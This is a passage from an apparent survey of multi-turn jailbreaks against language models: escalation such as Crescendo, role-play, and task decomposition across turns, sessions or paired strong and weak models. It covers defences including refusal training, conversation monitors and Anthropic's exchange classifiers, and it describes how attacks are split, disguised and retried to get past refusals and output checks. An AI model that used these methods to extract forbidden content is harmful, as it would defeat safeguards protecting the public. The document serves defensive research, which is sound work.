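The second case looks more like decomposition. In *Refused in Chat, Written in Code*, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested GitHub Copilot, an assistant built into a code editor, with four models from Anthropic and Google. They put 204 harmful requests from public test sets to each model, for a total of 816 trials per condition. They obtained eight harmful answers when they asked directly in the chat, eight when the model read the request from a file, and eight when they asked for the harmful material in a single code edit. When they sought the same material through a longer programming job, they obtained it in all 816 trials, after about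 six exchanges. Two experts confirmed that all 816 of these outputs were specific, usable and responsive to the harmful request.

The attack that Kumar and Maple describe is a jailbreak under the opening question, because the files that Copilot wrote contain the forbidden answers in full. Kumar and Maple do call the harmful objective "decomposed" across ordinary stages of software development, and say that no single turn contains all of it. The attack is an escalation because it depended on the earlier turns. The single code edit, which comes close to the replay test, asked for the same sort of material without the preceding work, and the models nearly always refused. Near the end of the attack, the researchers also asked openly for harmful content.

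A safeguard that reads only the chat could miss the attack, but one that inspects the files could detect it. Kumar and Maple recommend inspecting files and monitoring across turns, although they tested neither. They also caution that any safeguard must leave room for legitimate security research, which may involve the same kinds of files.

The hardest of the three is STING, an automated system that tests how far an agent will go along with an illegal plan (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026, *Helpful to a Fault*). One model invents a harmless-looking persona and divides the plan into phases. Another works through the phases in a single conversation with the agent, adapting its request whenever the agent refuses or falls short. The attack succeeds when the agent has completed every phase.

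Talokar and colleagues scored agents from 0 to 100 on how much of a harmful task they carried out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 16.0 when it received the task in one prompt and 32.3 under STING. GPT-5.1 went from 24.3 to 34.1. Some of the increase may come from extra attempts, because STING could try up to ten plans per task and they kept the highest score.

STING has features of both kinds. The persona resembles role-play, the retries resemble escalation, and the phases resemble subqueries. In one scenario, the agent makes a fake video of a politician shaking someone's hand and posts it as real. Each step in making the video may be acceptable. The post is harmful, but someone who saw only the post might not know that the video was fake. Whether any answer is forbidden when "read alone" therefore depends on how much the reader knows about the video's origin. However, the agent's session brings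 the pieces together, which is enough to reveal the aim.

Talokar and colleagues tried three defences on Qwen3-Next, an open model. In English, a classifier that screened the user's messages reduced the harmful-task score by only 3.8%, and one that screened both messages and replies reduced it by 12.5%. Adding a safety instruction to the agent's system prompt reduced it by 38.9%, but performance on harmless tasks fell by 5.7%. The instruction probably worked better because single messages contained little for the classifiers to flag, while the agent could apply the instruction to the whole conversation. In a case like this, I would care less about which kind of attack it is than about whether a safeguard checks the whole session, including the agent's actions.

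### Two meanings of "decomposition"

These cases are difficult partly because the literature uses "decomposition" both for splitting a task within one conversation and for splitting it across independent ones. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* uses independent queries, and *Magnet* focuses on separate sessions. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) use the word for a series of requests inside a single agent's record, all of which a monitor can read. The survey by Li and colleagues covers both kinds of splitting.

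Pramod and colleagues define a decomposition attack as a list of requests that together accomplish a harmful aim, although none does so alone. This is looser than the definition used here, because a request can fall short of the whole aim and still be forbidden. In their worked example, the agent sends a phishing email to collect passwords, logs in with them, and mails stolen data to the attacker. The email alone does not accomplish the theft, but no provider would permit it. Under the opening question, this attack is therefore a jailbreak, and a safeguard could stop it at the email.

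The training data for the multi-turn detector mentioned earlier use "task decomposition" loosely, as a category of jailbreak alongside "gradual escalation". Each of the 98,626 conversations is labelled a jailbreak if the model says something harmful in at least one turn, and safe otherwise. A chat in which the colleague collects both payroll averages would be labelled safe, so these labels don't train the detector to flag decomposition attacks in the strict sense.

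*One Word at a Time* (2026) also has "decomposition" in its subtitle, but it classes its method with attacks that build up over a conversation, such as Crescendo. Talokar and colleagues use the term "decomposition-style jailbreaks" and group the work of Glukhov and colleagues with a method that takes a prompt apart and reconstructs it. A broad term for everything that involves splitting is fine, but it causes problems when someone uses it to choose a defence.

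A monitor that receives all the parts of a split task in one conversation only has to recognise their purpose. When the parts are spread across separate conversations, the provider must first store records and link them, which raises questions of privacy and wrongful suspicion that a single-session monitor largely avoids. A good result on tasks split within one conversation is therefore no evidence that a monitor will detect tasks split across several accounts.

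For the same reason, anyone who reads that a product detects decomposition attacks should ask whether the test attacks included any forbidden answers and whether the monitor received all the parts together.

### Cases that stay unclear

Some campaigns combine both kinds of attack. An attacker might collect nine permissible answers and use a jailbreak to get the tenth, as appears to have happened in some recorded incidents. A single label makes little sense for such a campaign, so the analyst can sort it answer by answer, treating the tenth as a failure of refusal training or output checks and the other nine as an aggregation problem.

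An attack that stopped early is also hard to classify. A transcript of harmless questions about pay grades might be the start of an escalation that the colleague abandoned, or it might come from someone who just wanted the information. Replaying the requests won't distinguish the two, because the model would answer all of them.

An incomplete log causes the worst problem. Suppose the analyst has only the session in which the colleague asked for the average pay of the other four. The answer is permissible, the request works in a fresh conversation, and it relies on nothing earlier. These results fit a decomposition attack and the budget planner equally well, so the analyst cannot tell the two apart by reading that session more carefully. The analyst would need the other session or evidence from outside the service, such as Ana's salary turning up where it should not be.

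## Refusal training and output checks against escalation and role-play

Escalation and role-play defeat refusal training surprisingly often, even with models that decline the same request when someone makes it openly.

### Why a model trained to refuse gives way

Part of the reason is a lack of training on escalation. Developers can collect blunt harmful requests in a list and train any model to decline them. Escalations are harder to list because the attacker's next message depends on that particular model's last reply. Russinovich and colleagues made this point in 2024, when by their account every benchmark tested only single-turn jailbreaks. A model may therefore have learned to decline a direct question about Ana's salary but have had little training on the tenth message of a friendly conversation about pay grades.

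Refusal also competes with other things the model has learned. Developers train it to be helpful and follow instructions, and ordinary text teaches it to continue patterns. Russinovich and colleagues think Crescendo exploits the model's tendency to continue patterns and the weight it gives to recent text, especially its own. On this account, a model that has given five useful answers about pay tends to give a sixth.

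*ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a third explanation. It builds on evidence that refusal training is shallow, meaning that it mostly changes the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of a reply. The model learns to open with a refusal, but if it opens helpfully instead, the rest of the reply comes out much as it would have before safety training. By the last turn of an escalation, a helpful opening has become so natural that the refusal is lost before the model has written anything harmful.

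### How earlier turns change the reading of an answer

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) studied how a conversation affects a model's representations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. They used two versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model. One had ordinary safety training, and the other also had *circuit breakers*, which are meant to interrupt the model when it starts to produce something harmful. Developers install circuit breakers by training the model until its representations of harmful text point at right angles to the original ones, while those of harmless text stay as they were.

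When Zou and colleagues introduced circuit breakers in 2024, single-turn attacks not used in training succeeded only 3.8% of the time on average. In 2025, Bullwinkel and colleagues ran automated Crescendo attacks against a model with circuit breakers, 20 for each of ten harmful goals, and 54.2% succeeded. The two figures come from different experiments, so the gap between them does not measure the effect of extra turns. A cleaner comparison within the 2025 study shows that circuit breakers lowered Crescendo's success rate only slightly.

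To find out why, the researchers trained a small classifier to tell harmful answers from harmless ones using the model's representations of them. It was right more than 99% of the time on new single-turn examples. They then took the final, forbidden answers from five escalations they had carried out by hand, and gave the model each answer unchanged with varying amounts of the earlier conversation. The share of the answer that the classifier labelled harmful usually fell sharply as soon as they included one more exchange. With the full conversation, the answer's representations were closer to those of the harmless examples than to those of the harmful ones.

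In the payroll case, the sentence "Ana earns 60,000" would look like a leak by itself, but like one more remark about pay at the end of a long discussion of grades. Li and colleagues describe escalation in a similar way, with later requests seeming legitimate because earlier ones did.

When Bullwinkel and colleagues put the whole conversation into a single user message, so that nothing marked the earlier replies as the model's own, the results were nearly identical. The presence of the earlier text seems to matter more than who wrote it. This gives little support to the idea that models, like people in foot-in-the-door experiments, tend to stay consistent with their own earlier answers. It may also help explain why Ha and colleagues could compress so many multi-turn jailbreaks into one prompt. However, the study used only five conversations and one small model, which is too little to support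 a general theory, and Bullwinkel and colleagues offer theirs only as a possible explanation.

### What a fictional frame changes

In a role-play jailbreak, the fiction supplies the context at once. Novelists need convincing dialogue for their villains, so a useful model has to allow many things in a story that it would refuse as advice, and the attacker exploits this. But disclosing some content, such as Ana's real salary, does the same harm in a story as outside it.

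The scene with the clerk differs from a user's false claim about who they are. If the colleague says, "I'm the new payroll officer," the assistant can't check this from the text alone, and it could properly give the figure if the claim were true. The clerk is openly fictional, and the answer is still forbidden. An output check can therefore deal with the clerk scene by looking for the salary, while the supposed payroll officer's request calls for a login or some other proof of identity.

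In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) teach a model to look for eleven signs of manipulation. They class fiction and role-play as ways of reframing a request, but they put claims of authority and academic pretexts under social engineering, along with emotional pressure and attempts to build rapport.

Sometimes the rules forbid the fiction itself. Three of the fifteen tasks that Russinovich and colleagues wrote for Crescendo asked for a story or scene, one with a knife fight and two with sex. Such a story contains no hidden fact for a check to find, so the check has to judge the writing itself, and it will sometimes block honest authors by mistake.

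Old role-play scripts like "Do Anything Now" are no longer much of a threat. They spread widely, and Russinovich and colleagues note that input filters can block such prompts effectively once they are known. Newly invented scenes are harder to recognise. An unofficial summary of Anthropic's 2025 public jailbreaking challenge lists role-play among the techniques that worked, along with ciphers and substituted keywords.

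Success rates for role-play alone are hard to find because most tests of defences pool it with other jailbreaks. OpenAI's statement about GPT-6 Astra also covers jailbreaks in general, so it does not show whether role-play or escalation is now the greater danger.

### Training on whole conversations

Escalation and role-play attacks succeed only if the model gives a forbidden answer, which the model can refuse to give or an output check can catch. Developers can train the model to refuse at the turn where that answer would appear, and they can give a classifier examples of such answers.

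The most direct remedy is to train the model on multi-turn attacks, which its earlier training lacked. Ma, Liu and colleagues compared several ways of doing this on the same data, a mixture of harmless chats and conversations generated by five multi-turn attacks, including Crescendo. They tested the models on five collections of attacks. Against Llama 3.1 8B, the attacks succeeded 40.1% of the time on average before any extra training. Simply fine-tuning the model on safe replies reduced this to 24.1%.

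Their own method did better. Before each reply, the model writes a short assessment of what the user wants, then a decision to comply or refuse. The training rewards only the last turn of each conversation, where the forbidden answer would appear. In one version, another model judges whether the final reply is safe. In the other, a rule checks that the decision is "refuse" in conversations that began from a harmful goal and "comply" in the rest. Attack success fell to 7.1% with the judge and 9.6% with the rule.

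Removing the written decision but keeping the assessment of the user's intention lowered safety on every test, and against attacks written by people the model did worse than with no defence at all. Assessing intention was apparently not enough unless the model also had to commit to a decision in writing.

The defence made Llama refuse more harmless requests. XSTest is a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Llama wrongly refused 10% of them before the training and 20.4% to 21.6% afterwards. On a second test of the same kind, wrongful refusals rose from 30% to at least 50%. Since wrongful refusals on XSTest doubled, Ma, Liu and colleagues seem to understate the loss of helpfulness when they call it modest.

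### Labelling the turns that carry risk

A model could stop an escalation earlier if it could detect which of the harmless-looking turns mattered. *Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured this by removing one earlier exchange at a time from successful attacks and having the model answer the last message again. The new answer was safe in 47.1% of cases, so the removed exchange had been necessary to the attack, while the attack still worked in the other 52.9%.

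They used these results to build training data that labels intermediate turns supporting the attack separately from the final turn that does the harm. The model learned a different safe reply for each kind of turn. On Qwen2.5 7B, another small open model, the average success rate across three attacks fell from 62.2% to 9.0%.

He and colleagues say the intermediate labels allow earlier intervention, but in their own comparison the labels seem to have added very little safety. The same training without the labels brought the average down to 9.6% and did slightly better against one of the three attacks. The labels had a clearer effect on general ability. The model scored 35.6% on GPQA, a hard science test, with the labels and 32.0% without them.

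This may benefit honest users. An intermediate turn is usually an ordinary question that many people ask for ordinary reasons. If a model can still refuse the harmful request at the last turn, it has less need to treat earlier questions as suspicious.

### Reasoning about where a conversation is going

Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues*, leave the main model unchanged and place a small second model, STREAM, between it and the user. They had people label each turn of 2,177 attack dialogues for malicious intent and severity. A larger model then wrote reasons for the labels, and the researchers trained STREAM on the results. When STREAM detects a malicious aim in the dialogue, it attaches a warning to the user's message, but the main model still decides how to answer.

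With GPT-4.1 as the main model, STREAM cut Crescendo's success rate from 88% to 18%. It cut the success rate of X-Teaming, an attack in which several models plan and revise together, only from 100% to 90%. STREAM's special training clearly mattered, because average attack success was 79.3% with the same small model without that training and 40.7% with STREAM. These figures count only answers with the worst possible harm score, so more harmful answers probably got through than they show. STREAM also lowered GPT-4.1's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 91.3% to 87.2%, perhaps because warnings sometimes appeared on harmless questions.

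Miah and colleagues train the main model itself to reason about the conversation. Before each reply, it lists any of the eleven signs of manipulation that it finds. It then makes the strongest case that the user is honest and the strongest case that the user is manipulating it, and gives each a score for plausibility. Finally, it rates the risk from 1 to 5, which determines whether it answers fully, answers with caution or declines. The researchers included the two opposing cases because a model that considers only the danger tends to refuse whenever a subject is sensitive. (He and colleagues also call their method TRACE, but the two are unrelated.)

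In tests, Llama 3.1 8B detected at least one sign of manipulation in 4% of first turns and 85% of seventh turns during attacks. The rate stayed near zero throughout ordinary conversations. Two of the seven test attacks were not used in training, and their success rates fell from 80.8% to 20.0% and from 48.3% to 19.2%. The same training worked about as well on Qwen3 8B.

The table compares the four defences. Each attack rate is an average over the attacks used in that study. The last column gives the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model did not properly answer.

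| Defence | Guarded model | Attack success, before and after | XSTest failures, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation training with a written decision | Llama 3.1 8B | 40.1% → 7.1–9.6% | 10.0% → 20.4–21.6% |
| Labels on intermediate turns | Qwen2.5 7B | 62.2% → 9.0% | No figure in the main results |
| Separate model that adds warnings (STREAM) | GPT-4.1 | 83.3% → 40.7% | No figure in the main results |
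| Weighing two readings of the user's intent | Llama 3.1 8B | 74.9% → 14.5% | 7.2% → 6.4% |

The studies used different attacks and judges, so the table can't be used to rank the defences. But it does show that a defence can make conversations safer without causing more wrongful refusals. Two of the defences started from the same model, and one doubled its XSTest failures while the other barely changed them. The training data may explain part of the difference. Miah and colleagues included 600 conversations on sensitive but harmless subjects, while Ma, Liu and colleagues took their harmless examples from a general collection of chats.

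XSTest consists of single prompts, so it doesn't test whether a defence refuses harmless conversations that run over several turns. A budget planner who asks six careful questions about pay in a row looks more like an escalating attacker than anyone who sends one odd prompt. A defence that judges the whole conversation could often refuse such people and still do well on XSTest.

### Output checks that read the question too

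The early Crescendo experiments included an output check. Russinovich and colleagues obtained all ten of the forbidden answers they wanted from Gemini Pro, and a filter in Google's chat service caught two of them after the model had written them. It missed the other eight, so an output check can fail even when there is a forbidden answer to detect.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built a much stronger check for one narrow subject: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what is and isn't allowed. It permits high-school chemistry, for example, but not acquiring restricted chemicals. Language models then wrote many allowed and disallowed questions and answers, and rewrote them in other languages and as jailbreaks, including multi-turn ones. Anthropic trained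 one classifier on the inputs and another on the outputs. After every token, the output classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the reply as soon as the estimate passes a threshold.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that these classifiers cut jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests on chemical weapons, which used kinds of jailbreak held back from training. The classifiers added 0.38 percentage points to the share of real traffic that the system refused and increased computation by 23.7%.

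The classifiers were vulnerable because each read only one side of the exchange. Suppose the colleague asks the payroll assistant for a cake recipe in which the grams of flour are Ana's salary. The answer alone looks like a recipe with far too much flour, and only someone who has also seen the request can tell that it leaks her salary. Attackers used the same idea against Anthropic's classifiers by having the model refer to dangerous chemicals by harmless names. They also used payload splitting to hide harmful questions.

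In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic's researchers replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier that reads both sides of the conversation. Running it on every exchange took a lot of compute, so they put a classifier that needs less compute in front of it to pick out suspicious exchanges. In the final version, this first classifier is a *probe*, a very simple classifier that reads the main model's internal representations and so adds almost no compute.

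The researchers paid people to try to make each system answer eight weapons-related questions. They counted a high-risk vulnerability when a single attack got answers to more than five questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Per thousand attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
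| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The rates fall steadily, but they are based on very few vulnerabilities. If the first two systems were equally strong, a gap as large as the one between them would still appear about one time in four. The evidence for reading both sides is stronger when the three later systems are combined, because together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the first system. The drop from the third system to the fourth is too small to show an improvement by itself.

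Anthropic reports that the refusal rate fell by 87%, from 0.38% in the first published system to 0.05% in the final one. Compared with the older design as measured in the same paper, it fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%. The final rate is low, at one refusal in 2,000 requests. But most people never ask about anything close to weapons chemistry, so an average over all traffic is a poor guide to how often working chemists are refused. The researchers found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Matched controls from chemistry would properly measure the effect on chemists.

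The probe resembles the classifier that escalation fooled in the study by Bullwinkel and colleagues, since both judge an answer by the model's internal representations. The earlier classifier was trained only on single-turn examples, while Anthropic's training recipe includes multi-turn attacks, and a larger classifier also runs whenever the probe flags an exchange. These differences probably help against escalation, but the published results do not separate escalation from other jailbreaks, so they cannot confirm it.

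Even when a disguise works, it can make the model's answers less accurate. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of the researchers' difficult science questions correctly, but only 32.3% and 49% under two jailbreaks that broke up the question and disguised the answer. An attacker who cannot check the chemistry would have trouble using answers of that quality. The researchers were less reassured, because the difference between the two jailbreaks' scores suggests that somebody could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

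General-purpose classifiers have a harder task because they cover many subjects without a detailed list for each. In the tests by Miah and colleagues, a version of Llama Guard 3 adapted to multi-turn conversations reduced average attack success only from 74.9% to 55.1%. Anthropic's results are therefore good evidence about a few well-defined dangers but weaker evidence about everything else a model should refuse.

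### Skilled people and persistent programs

People are still better at jailbreaking models than most attack programs are. After the training by Ma, Liu and colleagues, automated attacks on one standard set of harmful goals succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B at most about 3% of the time. Attacks written by human testers succeeded 28.9% of the time with one version of the defence and 41.5% with the other. These attacks were replayed word for word from old conversations, so testers who could respond to the new refusals would presumably do better. Adding more harmful dialogues to the training helped against the human attacks, but wrongful refusals rose steeply and answer quality fell.

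Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic had a similar experience when they invited 405 people to attack an early prototype. They offered up to $15,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that works on nearly every question in a subject. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One apparent success was due to a programming error that let users receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. However, the prototype refused far too many harmless requests to be practical. In the later public challenge, against a more usable version, four participants passed all eight levels and one of them found a universal jailbreak.

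The paid testers then tried the two-stage exchange classifier, and none found a jailbreak that produced fully detailed answers to every question. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. Whether testing finds a jailbreak therefore depends heavily on who the testers are and what resources they have.

Attackers can also try again. Miah and colleagues tested their defended Llama against AutoDAN-Turbo, a program that invents its own single-prompt jailbreaks. The program succeeded on 11.7% of harmful goals within three attempts and 38.3% within ten, compared with 67.5% and 90.8% before the defence. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the 11.7% figure would imply about 34% after ten attempts, so repetition alone would explain most of the increase. Limiting retries would require some record of each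 account's activity.

None of these attackers had studied the defence they faced. Miah and colleagues warn that an attacker who knew the eleven signs could word prompts to avoid them, or try to interfere with the model's written reasoning. Kumar and Maple showed with GitHub Copilot that escalation can also work on newer commercial models.

### Monitors that read the whole conversation

Refusal training and output checks are not the only defences that suit escalation. A monitor that follows the conversation from turn to turn can help as well, without any change to the model. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, built one from instructions to existing language models. It rates the risk of the current message, R, from 1 to 5. It also judges whether the history of the conversation looks malicious and whether the model's last reply might help someone do harm, and combines those two judgements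 into a number, H. The score for the turn is

risk = R + (1 − (R − 1)/4) × H

The bracket gives the history most weight when the current message looks innocent. If the colleague's latest question about pay is rated 2 and H is also 2, the score is 2 + 0.75 × 2, or 3.5. An openly harmful message is rated 5 whatever came before it, so the history adds nothing. The monitor adds a penalty if the score has not fallen over three turns in a row. The model answers under extra safety instructions if the score is middling and refuses if it is high.

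X-Teaming, the attack that STREAM had little effect on, succeeded on 100% of a standard set of harmful requests against an unguarded Qwen2.5 7B and on 4.0% with the monitor. On Llama 3 8B, its success rate fell from 86.7% to 1.6%. More than 70% of the attacks first triggered a refusal on the second turn or later, so a monitor that examined only the opening message would have missed them. SAGE, a defence designed for single prompts, did much worse when the researchers applied it to each turn separately. It let through 86.2% of the X-Teaming attacks on Qwen and refused 99.6% of harmless XSTest prompts on Llama.

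With the new monitor, wrongful refusals on XSTest rose by only 2.8 percentage points on each model. But once the monitor refuses one message, it refuses everything else in that conversation. The rationale is that the rest of a malicious conversation will probably be malicious too. However, a single false alarm also stops an honest user from continuing, and XSTest doesn't measure this harm because it tests single prompts.

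Reading more of the conversation does not always help a detector. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Masoudi and colleagues (2026) adapted GradSafe, a detector designed for single prompts. GradSafe calculates how the model's weights would have to change to make a reply beginning with "Sure" more likely. Harmful prompts tend to call for similar changes, and GradSafe measures how closely a new prompt's changes resemble them. The researchers tried it on single messages, on groups of consecutive messages and on all of the user's messages together.

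The best version of the detector ranked a human-written attack above a harmless conversation 98% of the time when another model had written the harmless conversations, but 76% of the time when they were real conversations of similar length. A threshold chosen on the artificial conversations wrongly flagged more than 90% of the real ones. In the comparison with real conversations, the detector did best when given one message at a time, apparently because the harmless turns around a suspicious message made it harder to detect.

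The detector failed completely against Crescendo. Given single messages from the 149 successful escalations the researchers collected, it did no better than chance at telling them from ordinary chats. Given longer stretches, it rated the attacks as safer than the ordinary chats. The detector reads only what the user writes, so that it can act before the model replies, and in a successful escalation the user's messages stay close to ordinary ones until the end. The plainest evidence of the attack is the model's last answer, which an output check would read.

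## Why refusal training does not reach decomposition

In a decomposition attack, the model never gives a forbidden final answer that an output check could catch. If each subquery is permissible, the model also receives no request it should refuse. The colleague and the budget planner both ask, in the same words, for the average pay of the four people other than Ana. A model that decides from the request alone must refuse both at the same rate, say 30%, and no training can separate the two rates because the requests are identical.

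The problem remains even when attackers word their questions slightly differently from honest people. Suppose one in 10,000 people who ask about a subject is an attacker, and attackers are three times as likely as honest people to use a certain phrasing. A model that refuses questions with that phrasing would turn away about 3,300 honest people for each attacker.

Glukhov and colleagues made the general point in 2023 that a useful model has to permit the small parts of a harmful text, because nearly every harmless text consists of the same parts. They note that Isaac Asimov had found a similar loophole in his fictional laws of robotics, where several robots could together poison a human if each took a step that seemed innocent.

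The argument holds if the subqueries are permissible and honest people also send them. Experiments are needed to tell whether real attacks meet these conditions, and the results vary a good deal.

### Hard but harmless, easy but harmful

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) introduced the setting that most later experiments use. The attacker has a strong model that refuses harmful requests and a weak one that does not. Many harmful tasks combine a hard but harmless part with an easy but harmful one, so the attacker gives the hard part to the strong model and the harmful part to the weak one.

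In one test, the researchers tried to produce programs with a deliberate security hole, using 100 programming exercises and three possible holes for each. The strong model wrote a secure program from an ordinary specification, such as one for a script that lets users upload files of certain types and sizes. The weak model then edited the program to add the hole, and GPT-4 judged whether the result worked and was vulnerable. Claude 3 Opus alone never succeeded, and Llama 2 70B alone succeeded at most 3.3% of the time. The two models together succeeded 42.7% of the time.

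Claude 3 Opus also scored 0% when the researchers asked it to carry out both steps itself. Because of their refusal training, the Claude models nearly always refused the harmful requests, but the combined attack sent the harmful request to Llama instead. To stop the attack, Claude would have had to refuse to write a secure upload script, which programmers request for ordinary reasons.

The size of the gain depended on the weak model. With Claude 3 Opus's help, Mistral 7B went from 24.3% to 49.7%, but Mixtral 8x7B went only from 25.3% to 31.3%, and Llama 2 13B reached only 4.0%. Jones and colleagues used model-written exercises and a model judge, so the exact rates matter less than the jump from almost nothing to over 40%.

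### Fifty questions that strong models refuse

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) object that the earlier experiments did not test refusal, because the attacks obtained things the models would have given anyway. (The paper, revised in April 2026, first appeared as *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*.) They report that strong models do not refuse the example tasks Jones and colleagues gave. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet also answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, the test Glukhov and colleagues used in 2024.

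Brown and colleagues therefore wanted tasks that the attacker's own model fails and the guarded model refuses. On such tasks they could measure *misuse uplift*, which is how much more often an attacker succeeds with the guarded model than with a weaker unguarded one alone:

misuse uplift = success rate of the attack − success rate of the weak model asked directly

GPT-4.1 rewrote WMDP questions to make them more dangerous. A rewritten question was kept only if three strong models that rarely refuse agreed on the answer, a safety-trained Claude model refused it, and weak models got it wrong in at least four of five runs. About 1% of the questions passed, leaving 50 multiple-choice biology questions. A set of 15 cybersecurity questions showed less uplift, partly because models refused them less often.

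The test scores an answer as correct if it matches the one the three models agreed on, so it measures agreement with strong models, not verified biology. The filter also guarantees that the Claude models refuse most of the questions. GPT-5 was not used to select the questions, so its refusals are better evidence.

In the decomposition attack, a small open model, Qwen2.5 7B, split each question into subqueries, had the target answer them separately, and used the replies to choose an option. The researchers also tried an improved version with more subqueries, in which Qwen had been trained on only harmless examples to split questions. They compared both versions with four jailbreaks, including Crescendo, and allowed every attack twelve calls to the target per question. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

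| Target | Asked directly | Crescendo | Best of four jailbreaks | Decomposition (original / improved) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 13.0 | 18.7 | 45.3 / 50.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 20.7 | 46.7 | 41.6 / 46.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 52.7 | 67.3 | 52.8 / 65.6 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 53.3 | 56.7 | 52.0 / 68.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 65.3 | 70.7 | 68.4 / 74.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 86.0 | 88.7 | 79.3 / 82.0 |
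| o3-mini | 77.7 | 86.1 | 86.1 | 82.0 / 81.2 |

The GPT-5 results fit the argument well. The model almost never answers the questions when asked directly and resists all four jailbreaks, yet decomposition gets correct answers to about half of them. But on every other model, at least one jailbreak did better than the original decomposition attack. Brown and colleagues state that decomposition is "often stronger" than the best jailbreaks, but even the improved version has a clear lead only on GPT-5 and o3.

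Decomposition becomes the attacker's better choice when a model refuses reliably, even against jailbreaks. Jailbreaks did as well as decomposition or better on o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The first two answered most of the questions when asked outright, so there was little refusal to get around, and splitting a question may only lose information. In a separate test on WMDP questions, which GPT-4.1 answers willingly, splitting them lowered accuracy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused much more often than o3-mini or Gemini 2.5 Pro, but jailbreaks overcame its refusals. Stronger refusal training can therefore succeed against jailbreaks and leave decomposition as the attacker's best remaining option.

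The scoring exaggerates decomposition's lead over jailbreaks on GPT-5. A jailbreak that ends in a refusal scores zero, while the decomposition attack always ends with Qwen choosing one of four options. A blind guess would be right 25% of the time. A jailbreaker who guessed after every failure could raise Crescendo's score from 13.0% to at most about 35%. Decomposition would still lead, but by 10 to 16 percentage points instead of 32 to 38.

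Qwen alone does no better than chance on these questions, so decomposition against GPT-5 has an uplift of roughly 20 to 26 points. The jailbreaks of GPT-5 have negative uplift, because an attacker would do better by guessing. When Qwen both split the questions and answered the subqueries, it got 28% to 33% right, so most of the gain came from GPT-5's answers.

The uplift from a guarded model shrinks as the attacker's own unguarded model improves. Qwen2.5 72B scored 68% alone and 78% with help from GPT-5, while Qwen3 235B scored 73% with or without that help.

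### Where refusal still had some effect

GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the subqueries, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 42.0%. If the subqueries were as harmless as the argument requires, a well-trained model should have answered nearly all of them. Brown and colleagues also found that the attack succeeded more often against models that answered more subqueries. Refusal therefore probably weakened the attack, though it did not stop it.

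Some of the subqueries were probably not permissible. A small model split the tasks, and one published cybersecurity example includes a subquery that is still an open request for a way to disguise something malicious. To that extent, the attack was partly a jailbreak. GPT-5 may also have refused many innocent biology questions. The paper gives no refusal rate for matched controls, which would show how much of each was happening.

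Refusals were much rarer when Liao and colleagues split 600 harmful aims from many fields into five subqueries each. On average, eight models answered 89.7% of the subqueries without even a partial refusal. Brown and colleagues used different subjects and a different splitting model, but the result shows that 48.3% is not a general rate for decomposition attacks. The DeepSeek model refused outright most often, at 11.1%, and its combined answers tended to be less useful for the harmful aim. Liao and colleagues think this is because an outright refusal leaves the attacker with nothing to combine.

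Comparing different models cannot isolate the effect of refusal training either. GPT-5 differs from o3-mini in much more than its willingness to refuse, and a more capable model gives an attacker better answers when it does reply. A cleaner experiment would send the same subqueries and matched controls to one model before and after refusal training. Brown and colleagues did not do this. Their results show that decomposition can succeed against a model that refuses strongly, but not how much decomposition the training prevents.

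### Detecting a subquery from its text

A separate classifier that reads one prompt at a time faces the same difficulty as the model. Brown and colleagues tested this by splitting questions into subqueries. The questions came from their own set, which models refuse, and from WMDP, which models answer. They then tested whether a classifier, Llama Guard 3, could tell which source a subquery came from, and repeated the test with jailbreak prompts.

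The scores below are AUC values. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen harmful example higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect classifier gets 1. Llama Guard scored 0.60 on subqueries and 0.71 on jailbreak prompts. After further training on 20% of the examples, it scored 0.76 on subqueries and 0.89 on jailbreak prompts.

Training raised the classifier's score above 0.5, the most it could have reached if the two sets of subqueries were indistinguishable, so the text contained some evidence of where each subquery came from. However, the classifier was trained on the same attack it was tested on, and an attacker who splits tasks more carefully might remove some of that evidence. In Llama 3 8B's internal representations, most subqueries lay near the questions that models answer, and they lay closer when the original question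 was split into more parts.

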